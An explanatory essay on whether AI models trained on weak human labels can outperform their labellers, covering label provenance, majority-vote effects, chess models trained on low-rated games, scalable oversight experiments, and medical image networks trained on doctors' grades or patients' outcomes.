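# Can AI models trained on weak human labels know more than their labellers? Training data, human-plus-AI scores and the controls that tell sources apart

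## What is claimed, and where an answer can come from

Many AI models learn a task from answers that people supply. Such a model sometimes scores higher on a test than anyone whose answers it learned from, even though a perfect copy of those people would repeat their mistakes. This has happened in chess, medical imaging and question answering. Similarly, people who answer questions with an AI's help can beat their own unaided score. Whether the model "knows more" than the people depends on where the extra right answers came from, and you can't tell that from the score alone.

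Suppose a company wants a model that answers yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether a patient on one drug can safely take another. It hires nine people with no medical training, has each of them answer the same few thousand questions, and trains a language model on their answers. Then it tests the nine people and the model on 100 new questions for which physicians wrote the answer key. The people get between 56 and 63 right, and the model gets 70. Someone at the company says that the model knows more medicine than the people who trained it.

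### Labels and the stages of training

A label is an answer, a rating or a piece of example behaviour that a model trains on. A labeller is whoever supplies it, usually a person but sometimes another model. The nine people supply weak labels, meaning labels from someone who often gets the task wrong. A physician's answers to the same questions would be expert labels. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the labellers whose knowledge is in question. Here the physicians' answer key serves as ground truth, though physicians also make mistakes, and for some questions a biopsy or a year of follow-up would be more reliable.

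The company started with a model that had already been through pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text includes medical textbooks and journal articles, but also forum posts by people who are wrong about their own illnesses. In post-training, developers then train the model further on demonstrations, ratings or rewards to turn it into an assistant. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes the two usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in a set of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Readers can't tell from either name where the demonstrations or rewards came from. A set of demonstrations can contain human answers, a stronger model's answers or solutions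 found by a search program, and the training procedure is the same for all of them.

So one needs a record of who or what produced each label, and what they knew or could see at the time. This record, called label provenance, is often missing. Lao (2026), in *Position*, criticises this in computer vision, where researchers call a method "unsupervised" if nobody labelled the images. Human judgement still shapes the data, for example when a photographer puts a tiger in the middle of the frame and whoever builds the dataset decides to keep the picture. Lao reviewed 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title, published between 2020 and 2025 at a leading vision conference, and found that they relied increasingly on models pretrained by others. Authors may therefore credit their own method with an ability that came from the pretrained model. Lao declines to examine individual papers for this error,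 so the review doesn't show how often it happens. The same risk applies to the nine labellers, who may be the last and least informed of the thousands of people whose knowledge went into the model.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The model knows more than its labellers" can mean three things.

The weakest claim is that the model does better than any single labeller. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a model as "transcending" its sources if its average reward on the test exceeds the highest average reward of any single source. In the example, the best labeller scored 63 and the model scored 70, so the claim holds.

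A stronger claim is that the model does better than all the labellers combined. To check it, the company takes the most common of the nine answers to each question and marks that as if it were one person's paper. The result is a pooled-labeller baseline. Say it comes to 73. The model's 70 falls short, and the second claim fails on the same score that supported the first. (This doesn't prove that the model got its answers from the pool. It only means that nothing in the score requires any other source.)

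The third and strongest claim is that the model exceeds the human record, meaning it is right where no human source had the answer. The company's test cannot support this claim at any score, because physicians wrote the key and all 100 answers were therefore already known. The same is true of any exam whose key people wrote from what they already knew. Evidence for this claim has to come from somewhere else, such as a laboratory result that arrives after the model's answer, or a proof that others can check.

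People slide from the first claim to the third easily, because the everyday phrase covers both.

### Where the extra answers can come from

When the model gets a question right that a given labeller got wrong, there are at least seven places the answer could have come from:

- Another labeller had it. If the nine people make different mistakes, the right answer is often the most common one, and training pulls the model towards the common answer.
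- The pretraining text contained it. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, used health advice as her main example for this reason: GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had taken in a huge amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to advise better than strangers on Reddit.
- An expert supplied it in post-training. The company may have started from a commercial assistant whose maker paid physicians to write or rate answers, and it may have no way of finding out.
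- The test leaked. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Old exam papers sit on public websites with the key attached.
- The world supplied it, as an outcome or a reward. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Cotra takes as her contrast case, learned from wins and losses, and no person had to recognise a good move. Cotra suggests the same for a stock-picking model trained with hindsight on which prices rose. In medicine the outcome might be whether the patient recovered.
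- A human partner had it. This applies when a person and an AI answer together.
- The model inferred it, from facts that no single source had put together.

Several of these can operate at once, and usually do.

There is clean evidence for the first source, because Abreu and colleagues built a setting that rules out the others. They invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on what the experts "wrote". Pretraining could not help, since the facts did not exist before the experiment. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the test statements correctly. The experts' errors were random and independent, so they scattered over many wrong answers while the right one kept recurring. Real non-experts, however, share misconceptions,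 as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a vote among people with the same misconception will repeat it. A model can still do well in that case if people write mostly about what they know, so that lawyers, for example, supply most of the text about law.

Labellers may also know more than their own answers show. Cotra discusses a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a model trained on human ratings wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the posters had. The raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one, and the model mostly stayed within what they could recognise. Someone who compares a model with its labellers' unaided answers will credit the model with knowledge that came from the raters.

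Suppose the company lets its nine people consult the model, and together they get 78. This is a human-plus-AI score, the accuracy of people who answer with an AI's help. It is higher than the score of the people alone or the model alone, but they may have reached it without discovering anything jointly, if the people answered what they knew and copied the model on everything else. The score expected from this habit is the deferral baseline, and only a result above it needs further explanation.

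### Elicitation, teaching and new inference

Training on weak labels can get a model to use knowledge it already has, which researchers call elicitation, or it can teach the model something new. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hope for elicitation. They argue that a weak supervisor need not teach a strong model a new skill if the model already has the skill from pretraining and only needs a signal of which task to do. They also warn that pretraining on human text may make this artificially easy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further, citing claims that pretrained models are already strong at the tasks people want and that post-training adds little.

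If this is what happened at the company, the model learned almost no medicine from the nine labellers. It would have learned from their labels that the task was to answer medical questions correctly with yes or no, and its medical knowledge would have come from pretraining text written by physicians and researchers.

Accuracy cannot distinguish the two jobs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same poor score before training, and both can improve with more data. They also explain how very few examples can bring out a lot of hidden ability. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct in some sense. A single labelled example shows which kind of reply is wanted without teaching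 the model any arithmetic.

Their proposed measure is excess description length. For each training example, take the model's prediction error on the label when it first meets it, subtract the final model's average error on fresh test examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ [ℓᵢ − L_test]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th label before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on the test. If losses are measured in bits, the total estimates how much information the labels contributed that carries over to new questions. Labels drawn at random contribute about zero. The total depends on the training method, and the paper's examples are toy models, so the formula is more a way to state the question precisely than a finished test.

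Li and Liu draw the line elsewhere, at what they call accessible support: the behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts. Training that makes such behaviours more frequent is elicitation. Training that brings new ones within reach is creation. Their mathematics shows how dramatic mere elicitation can look. When reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point, the trained probability q of an answer y is proportional to its old probability p times an exponential of its reward R:

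q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Suppose the right answer had a probability of 1% and a popular wrong answer had 50%. The right answer becomes the more likely of the two once the reward gap divided by β exceeds the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a β of 0.25 is enough. A test that records only the model's most likely answer then changes from wrong to right, even though the original model would very probably have produced the right answer within a few hundred tries. The number of tries that should count as "within reach" is a choice, and Li and Liu concede that their concept has no unique estimator.

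New inferences from old facts are hard to classify under any of these definitions. Suppose one paper reports that drug A blocks a certain liver enzyme, and another that the body uses this enzyme to clear drug B. Nobody has written that A makes B build up in the blood, but a model correctly infers it. If new knowledge must not follow from old knowledge, this inference isn't new, and neither is any mathematical theorem. If new knowledge only has to be previously unstated, a pocket calculator produces it whenever someone multiplies two long numbers for the first time. When people say an AI discovered something, they mean that the inference was both unstated and hard to make, and difficulty is a matter of degree.

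Even the middle claim, that a model exceeds "the labellers combined", can be ambiguous, because combining labellers can mean counting their answers or letting them confer. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that need two facts, where no simulated expert held both. A vote among the experts could not supply the answer, so a model that gets it right beats the vote. But two experts who talked to each other could have worked it out quickly. The usual baseline counts answers, which is easier than letting labellers confer, but it makes the model look better on questions like these.

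### Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors

The question matters most to people who expect AI systems to become better than humans at the work humans are meant to check. Developers steer today's assistants largely by having people rate their outputs, which works when the raters can tell good from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater can reliably judge. Specialists face this limit too. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from tasks so broad that any one expert can give only a weak signal about them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use "scalable oversight" to mean supervision that stays reliable once models pass the human level.

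If training on weak labels can get a model to give correct answers that no expert had, there is some hope of supervising systems that surpass human experts. The experiments are much weaker evidence for this if the extra answers came from experts, through the pretraining text or post-training, because no experts will be able to write such text for problems beyond the human level.

Cotra, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wrote in a personal capacity, proposed a way to study the problem before it arises. Researchers would choose a task at which the model is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, more capable than one and less capable than the other. They would then look for a method that lets the less capable group get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could. In her examples the experts go first. For instance, software engineers fine-tune a coding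 model with their own demonstrations and feedback, and this model becomes the reference. People who cannot code then try to match it in some other way, perhaps by using other models to explain technical terms or by splitting the problem into small pieces. In an appendix, she adds that the tools the non-experts use should not draw on the experts' knowledge.

A commenter on the post stated the condition more sharply, saying that the experts must be absent from training and that no data from them may enter it. Cotra endorsed this in her reply and said she should have stressed it more. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first experiment based on the proposal, made it a rule. The non-experts may not use any help or input from the experts, including existing written materials, and the experts take part only at the end of each cycle, to grade. Bowman and colleagues keep the expert-trained reference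 model as something to grade against. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still assigns the roles this way, with an expert who evaluates the output but does not help produce it.

The rule governs the people in the experiment, but it is much harder to apply to the model they are given. In Bowman and colleagues' illustration, non-clinicians may not consult the medical literature, but their language model has memorised large parts of it. This is intentional, since their task is to get reliable advice from a model that has absorbed both good and bad medicine. Expert labels in post-training are a more serious problem. If physicians have already written or rated answers to teach the model which medicine to repeat, they have done part of the non-experts' job, and a good final grade no longer shows that the non-experts' method works.

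## A chess model trained only on weak players' games

A commercial assistant includes whatever experts put into it. In chess, a researcher can avoid this by training a small model from scratch on only weak players' games. Lichess, a free chess site, keeps a public database of games, with a rating for each player that rises with wins and falls with losses. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports a mean rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 500 above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the available points.

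McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, a chess model, to predict a human player's next move rather than to play strongly. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. Yet Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports a Lichess blitz rating of 1487 for the version trained on players rated around 1100. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain that this version resembles a committee of 1100-rated players more than any one member, because the members' odd mistakes average out.

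### Training under a rating cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) based an experiment on this observation in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained three models on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models, called ChessFormers, are transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) with 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A ChessFormer reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. It is never shown a board or given the rules. To play, it continues the string, and it loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts.

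Zhang and colleagues rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a chess engine that is far stronger than any human at full strength but has weaker settings. They first rated Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 through several hundred games on Lichess against three versions of Maia. The levels' ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of roughly 45 to 60 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. Because the ratings come from games against engines, a model that does unusually well or badly against engines could be misrated, but it's hard to see how that could account for several hundred points.

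The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although another passage of the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. So a model that had seen only the weakest few percent of players ended up near the average Lichess user. Millions of people play better than that, so the result has no bearing on whether a model can exceed the human record. It does show a model far outplaying everyone it learned from, with no pretraining text and no expert ratings to explain it. (The chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues gave to GPT-4-family models are a harder case, because those models had a pretraining stage.)

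### Temperature and the average player

The high ratings appeared only when the models ran at a very low temperature. At each turn a model assigns a probability to every continuation, and the temperature, written τ, sets how it turns these probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it plays a 10% move one time in ten. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

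p_τ(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/τ)

As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but their version has the same limit.

Suppose a queen is under attack and only one move saves it. Ana and Tom each play that move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, Ana always makes one blunder and Tom always makes a different one. A model trained on equal numbers of their games learns the average, which is 40% for the saving move and 30% for each blunder. At a temperature of 1, it saves the queen 40% of the time, as often as Ana or Tom. At 0.5 it does so 47% of the time, at 0.1 about 90%, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, practically always.

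Both players get this position wrong more often than right, and a count of their favourite moves would be a tie between two blunders. The saving move wins because it is the only one that both of them sometimes play. When Zhang and colleagues say that low temperature amounts to a majority vote, they mean a vote in which each player answers many times. (A ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time, so strictly speaking it votes on characters, which need not select the same move.)

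They also prove four propositions about when this works. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that player i makes move y in position x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that move. R(f) is the average reward of a way of playing f over the test positions. In this notation, the condition for "transcending" that Abreu and colleagues took over from this paper is

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where f̂ is the learned model and the maximum runs over all k players. If each training position gets its move from a player chosen at random, a model that fits the data perfectly learns the average of the players' probabilities. Its reward is then the average of their rewards:

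R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

By Proposition 1, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't play better than the best player it was trained on, because its expected score is an average of the players' scores, and an average can't be higher than the top score.

By Proposition 2, low-temperature sampling beats the best player if and only if always taking the most probable move does. Two further results describe cases where both do. Proposition 3 covers games from just one player, who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. If the player moves at random on 40% of turns and there are 30 legal moves, they make the best move about 61% of the time. At low temperature, a model trained on those games makes the best move every time.

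In Proposition 4, each player is perfect in some positions and moves at random in the rest. Suppose 100 players face a position with 30 legal moves, and only one of them knows the right move. Averaged over all the players, the right move has a probability of 4.3% and every other move has 3.3%, so the right move is still the most likely. This is only because the other 99 players choose at random. If just two of them always chose the same wrong move, that move would be the most likely instead.

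To see where the gain came from in real games, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games in which the model capped at 1000 had played at low temperature against Stockfish's level 1. At every turn, they compared the model's move with 100 alternatives drawn at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, in some of which it exceeded five percentage points. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but lose games through single blunders.

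### The pooled-labeller baseline

This effect is not specific to neural networks. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* gives the example of a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton found that their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

With yes-or-no questions the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose five labellers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

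10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

By the same calculation, nine independent labellers who are each right 60% of the time together reach 73%, the figure assumed for the nine non-experts in the medical example.

Now suppose that all five labellers share a misconception on one question in five. On the remaining questions they err independently and each is right 87.5% of the time, so each still scores 70% overall.

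| How the labellers' errors relate | Each labeller | Majority of five | Limit with very many labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on every question | 70% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Shared misconception on 20% of questions | 70% | 78.7% | 80% |
| All errors shared | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Voting cannot correct the shared errors, however many people take part. Since all three groups have the same individual scores, calculating the pooled-labeller baseline requires the labellers' separate answers, not just their scores.

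The pooled answer isn't always the hardest standard to beat. If one labeller is right 95% of the time and four are right 55% of the time, the majority is right 74% of the time, so a model that scored 80% would beat the majority but do worse than the best labeller. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) separates four standards: the average human's error, the error of the pooled answer, the best single human's error, and the error of whichever human is best on each question. Cunningham notes that either the pooled answer or the best single human can be the harder of the two to beat.

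The last standard is far stricter than a vote. In the group of five with independent errors, at least one person is right on 99.8% of the questions. This overstates their knowledge, because on a yes-or-no question somebody is usually right by luck. Still, the labels nearly always included the right answer, and the vote was wrong on about one question in six.

Chess players share errors. Anderson and colleagues report that when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. They also show a position where Maia predicts that players stop making a tempting wrong move at a rating of around 1500. In such a position, a vote among 1000-rated players would choose the mistake. A Lichess blogger who compared versions of Maia found that in most positions, either all of them played the right move or all of them played a wrong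 one.

Zhang and colleagues compared their models with the rating caps and did not hold a vote among 1000-rated players. Their result therefore supports the claim that the model exceeds each labeller. They suggest that the model works like such a vote, which would make it as strong as the pool voting together. Holding the vote would mean gathering a crowd of weak players and playing their most popular move at every turn against the same Stockfish levels. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, describe such a vote in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players, but as a thought experiment.

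The model also cannot have just counted votes in its data, because after about move 15 nearly every position in the database is unique and has only one recorded move. To play the move a vote would have chosen, the model must estimate from similar positions what other players would have done. Zhang and colleagues find signs of this inside the network, which represents similar openings in similar ways and separates won positions from lost ones. Such estimates provide more than a tally of recorded moves could, but no more than the players could as a group, since they could look at the new position and vote on it.

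### Why the model capped at 1500 gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. If weak players make many different mistakes, a 1000-rated player looks like a 1500-rated player plus noise, and voting removes the noise. Stronger players agree more, so voting has less noise to remove.

To test this, the researchers measured how widely players spread their choices in common positions, using entropy, which is zero when everyone plays the same move and highest when all legal moves are equally popular. As predicted, average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500. The measurement covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle game. High entropy also shows only that players disagree, not that the best move is the most popular. The clearest support comes from an artificial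 task in which five simulated labellers sorted data points into ten classes using distorted versions of the correct rule. The model beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

Another plausible explanation for the chess result is that 1500 is about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing a board. That would also explain why all three models ended up near 1500, and experiments with only three caps can't separate the two explanations. Maia gives some reason to doubt that diversity is the full explanation, because Anderson and colleagues say that every version, including those trained on 1500-rated and 1900-rated players, plays above its own band. The comparison is imperfect, since a Maia version learns only from players near the top of its range, while the ChessFormer capped at 1500 also learned from everyone weaker. Still, it suggests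 that games between 1500-rated players contain enough scattered error for a model to improve on them.

### What the games contain besides the players' moves

Each transcript ends with the result: 1-0, 0-1 or 1/2-1/2. A model trained to predict every character must learn to predict the result too, which requires recognising who is winning. The result is set by the rules of chess and not by any player's choice of move, so it is a small example of an answer that comes from the world. Zhang and colleagues say that they gave the model no reward information, which is true in the sense that they never trained it to prefer wins. But learning to predict results could also improve its choice of moves, since the same network does both. Retraining without the results would show whether this matters. Maia isn't a cleaner comparison, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg explicitly trained it to predict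 the winner as well as the move.

The moves aren't all weak players' own work either. Amateurs memorise openings that stronger players worked out, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left the first ten moves (five by each side) out of their tests. A few players may also have cheated with an engine, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg consider the database almost free of cheating.

But Lichess games are quick, typically 3 to 10 minutes per player, so some of the blunders that voting removes are probably moves the same player would have rejected with more time. To that extent, the model is recovering what individual players already knew but didn't show in their games.

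### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu and colleagues think a model can outperform its sources in three ways, one of which is voting, which they call skill denoising. Their experiment with invented facts, in which 100 unreliable experts produced an accurate model, also confirms Proposition 1, because at a temperature of 1 the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

In skill selection, people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a physician each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on a mixed exam. If they write equal amounts about both fields, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the physician writes 80% of the text about medicine, the model scores 78% at the same temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out,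 because it assumes that every author is equally likely to have answered each question.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented world into 5,000 topics and gave each simulated expert accurate knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they stuck closely to their own topics. It fell when the experts wrote more about topics they didn't know. Cunningham expects the same weakness in real text on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most are often the least accurate.

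Skill generalization concerns questions that need facts from two experts. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, and the question asks which award the film's writer won. For this test, Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on the single facts plus 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both steps. It correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

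Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner that prefers simple solutions will chain facts together once that takes less storage than memorising the two-step answers separately. By this reasoning the model should have done better, because their world has only about 54,500 single facts, fewer than the 80,000 examples. It still failed on most of the questions. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate name before answering. They point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because an expert knew each step.

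Denoising and selection therefore produce no answers that the group lacked. With denoising, the right answer was already the most common one, and with selection, at least one member knew it and wrote it down. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* treats the chess paper as a first step toward understanding AI as a channel for collective intelligence, which seems right for denoising and selection. Only generalization produces answers that no member had given, and even then the group already had all the pieces of knowledge needed. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", where one of those pieces is missing. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

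Chess programs can play better than human experts when something other than people also corrects them during training. Leela, an open-source engine, learns from the results of games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million such games are enough to take it from random moves to superhuman play. They trained each version of Maia on the same number of human games, and the version trained on games by 1100-rated players played at about the strength of an average amateur.

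## Medical image models trained on doctors' readings or on patients' outcomes

Medical images come with two kinds of label. A judgement label is a grade or diagnosis that a doctor gives after looking at the image. An outcome label is a fact about the patient that nobody read off the image, such as how much pain the patient reports. A network trained on judgement labels learns from people who looked at the same images, much as the chess models learned from people who looked at the same positions. A network trained on outcome labels can learn to use features of the image that no doctor notices.

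### Thirty-one doctors in one network

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors check for this by grading photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, from healthy to the most advanced disease. They often disagree: Guan, Gulshan and colleagues reported in *Who Said What* (2018) that two experts gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time. When one expert graded the same image twice, the two grades matched 70.7% of the time.

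Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the 126,522 photographs in the training set, but most of them saw only a small part of the collection. The usual approach is to average the grades for each photograph and train on the average. But if one doctor grades every image a step too severely, any photograph that only that doctor graded will have too high an average, and the network has no way to correct for this.

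Guan and colleagues instead gave their network 31 separate outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for everybody else combined. The outputs share the layers that analyse the image. Each training photograph adjusts only the outputs for the doctors who graded it, so the severe doctor's habit stays in that doctor's output. For a new photograph, the network predicts a grade from each output and averages the 31 predictions, which resembles a majority vote but doesn't require any doctor to see the photograph.

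A second stage of training gives each doctor's output a weight. For each training photograph, the network combines the predicted opinions of the doctors who did not grade it and compares the result with the grades from those who did. Outputs that bring the combined prediction closer to those grades get more weight. A doctor who makes unusual mistakes therefore gets more weight than an equally accurate one who makes the same mistakes as everyone else.

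Three retina specialists set the ground truth by grading 3,547 test images and discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues kept these grades out of the training data. The network trained on average opinions got 23.83% of the test images wrong. Modelling the doctors separately reduced this to 21.86%, and weighting them reduced it to 20.58%, or about 115 fewer mistakes than the network trained on averages. An established algorithm that estimates each labeller's reliability and corrects the labels accordingly reduced the error by only 0.09 percentage points. The new method gained less on the question clinics use for referrals, whether the disease is at least moderate, where the error fell from 9.92% to 9.07%.

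These comparisons are all between networks, so they don't show directly that the best one was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors' agreement rate of 55.4% suggests that the average doctor was right on at most about 74% of the images, because two doctors who are both right must agree (0.744² = 0.554). The network matched the specialists on 79.4% of the test images, so it probably did better than its average labeller, although the two figures come from different images and the test images may have been easier. A vote among the doctors would be a harder standard, but Guan and colleagues did not hold one on the test images.

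The network started from weights trained on photographs of everyday objects and was not trained on medical text, so its gain over the averaging network must have come from the doctors' own grades.

### How bad the labels can be

Guan and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known correct labels, to show how far a network can outperform its labels. They replaced some of the training labels with a wrong digit chosen at random. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of the test digits. It misread 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

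The wrong labels are scattered, as the chess players' blunders were. At the 80% setting, 20% of the images of a 4 are labelled 4 and about 9% are labelled with each of the other nine digits, so 4 is still the most common label.

Guan and colleagues also calculate how much information such a label carries about the true digit:

I = ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/9) ≈ 0.044

A correct label carries ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of information, which is about 52 times as much as a noisy one. By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels should be as useful as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

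The demonstration depends on random errors, as Guan and colleagues say, but ophthalmologists probably tend to miss the same faint lesions. The researchers also made the noisy labels by altering correct ones, so the right answers were already in the training data.

### What an outcome label adds

Given enough data, a network trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average label of all images that look like x:

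f(x) = E[label | image = x]

With judgement labels, f(x) is the average opinion the doctors would have of the image. Averaging removes the random errors of individual doctors but not the errors they share. With outcome labels, f(x) is the average outcome among patients whose images look like this one, whether or not any doctor can see why such images go with that outcome.

Suppose a faint line appears on some knee X-rays, and radiologists have never paid attention to it. Of the patients with the line, 60% report severe pain, compared with 30% of the others. If the radiologists' grades are the same with or without the line, nothing in those grades will train a network to respond to it. A network trained on pain reports will learn to associate the line with severe pain. It will learn the same association even if the line comes from a scratch on the scanner at a clinic whose patients happen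 to be in more pain.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

In 2021, a team of researchers in computer science, economics and public health tried this with data from real patients. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and is based on features such as bony growths and a narrowed joint space. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make their pain worse, or the grade might miss damage in their knees, since the scale's developers worked decades ago with white British patients.

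The team used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US dataset on people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Patients had filled in a survey that scored the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The team trained a network on the X-rays and pain scores of 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295.

Radiologists did contribute to the training, because the network also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that they had recorded. The team added these to steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, but afterwards used only the predicted pain score.

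On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. When the team compared patients with the same grade, a gap of 9.7 points remained. When it compared patients with the same predicted score, the gap was 6.1 points. In this statistical sense, the grade accounts for 9% of the racial gap (with a margin of 3% to 16%) and the network's score for 43% (33% to 56%). The gaps by income and education show a similar pattern:

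| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Share the radiologists' grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network still predicts any one patient's pain poorly. Its score explains 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade, so it does better than the standard reading of the same image. It doesn't exceed its labellers, because they are the patients, who know their own pain far better than the network can predict it. The comparison with the radiologists also favours the network, because they were grading joint damage and nobody had asked them to predict pain.

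The network may have gained its advantage just by grading more consistently than a radiologist, removing noise as the 31-doctor network did. Kellgren–Lawrence grades are noisy. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* cites studies that found reliability of 0.56 to 0.80 between readers and consistency of 0.26 to 0.88 for a single reader.

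The results don't fit this explanation well. When the team trained a similar network to predict the grades, it reproduced most of their variation, so reading noise can make up only a limited share of it. Even if a quarter of the variation in grades were noise, removing all of it would raise the share of the variation in pain that the grades explain from 10% to only about 13%. The link between the original network's score and pain was also just as strong after the team adjusted for the grade and the 18 other features. The score still explained 15% of the variation in pain when the team cut it down to five steps, so its finer scale doesn't account for its advantage over the grades either. Among patients who started with equal pain, those with worse scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

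### Sex from a photograph of the retina

For retinal photographs there is more direct evidence that experts lacked the information. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts from the patients' records, including their sex. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5, and the network reached 0.97 in two separate groups of test patients. (Some later papers, including *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, report this as 97% accuracy, which is a different measure.)

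Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph better than chance, according to tests cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Each patient's sex was already on file, so the network's individual answers were not new. But nobody could read it from the retina, so the network can't have copied that ability from a labeller. The 2025 paper extends the result to patients with diabetic retinopathy. Its networks learned from a small set of photographs and did at least as well as earlier networks trained on small datasets.

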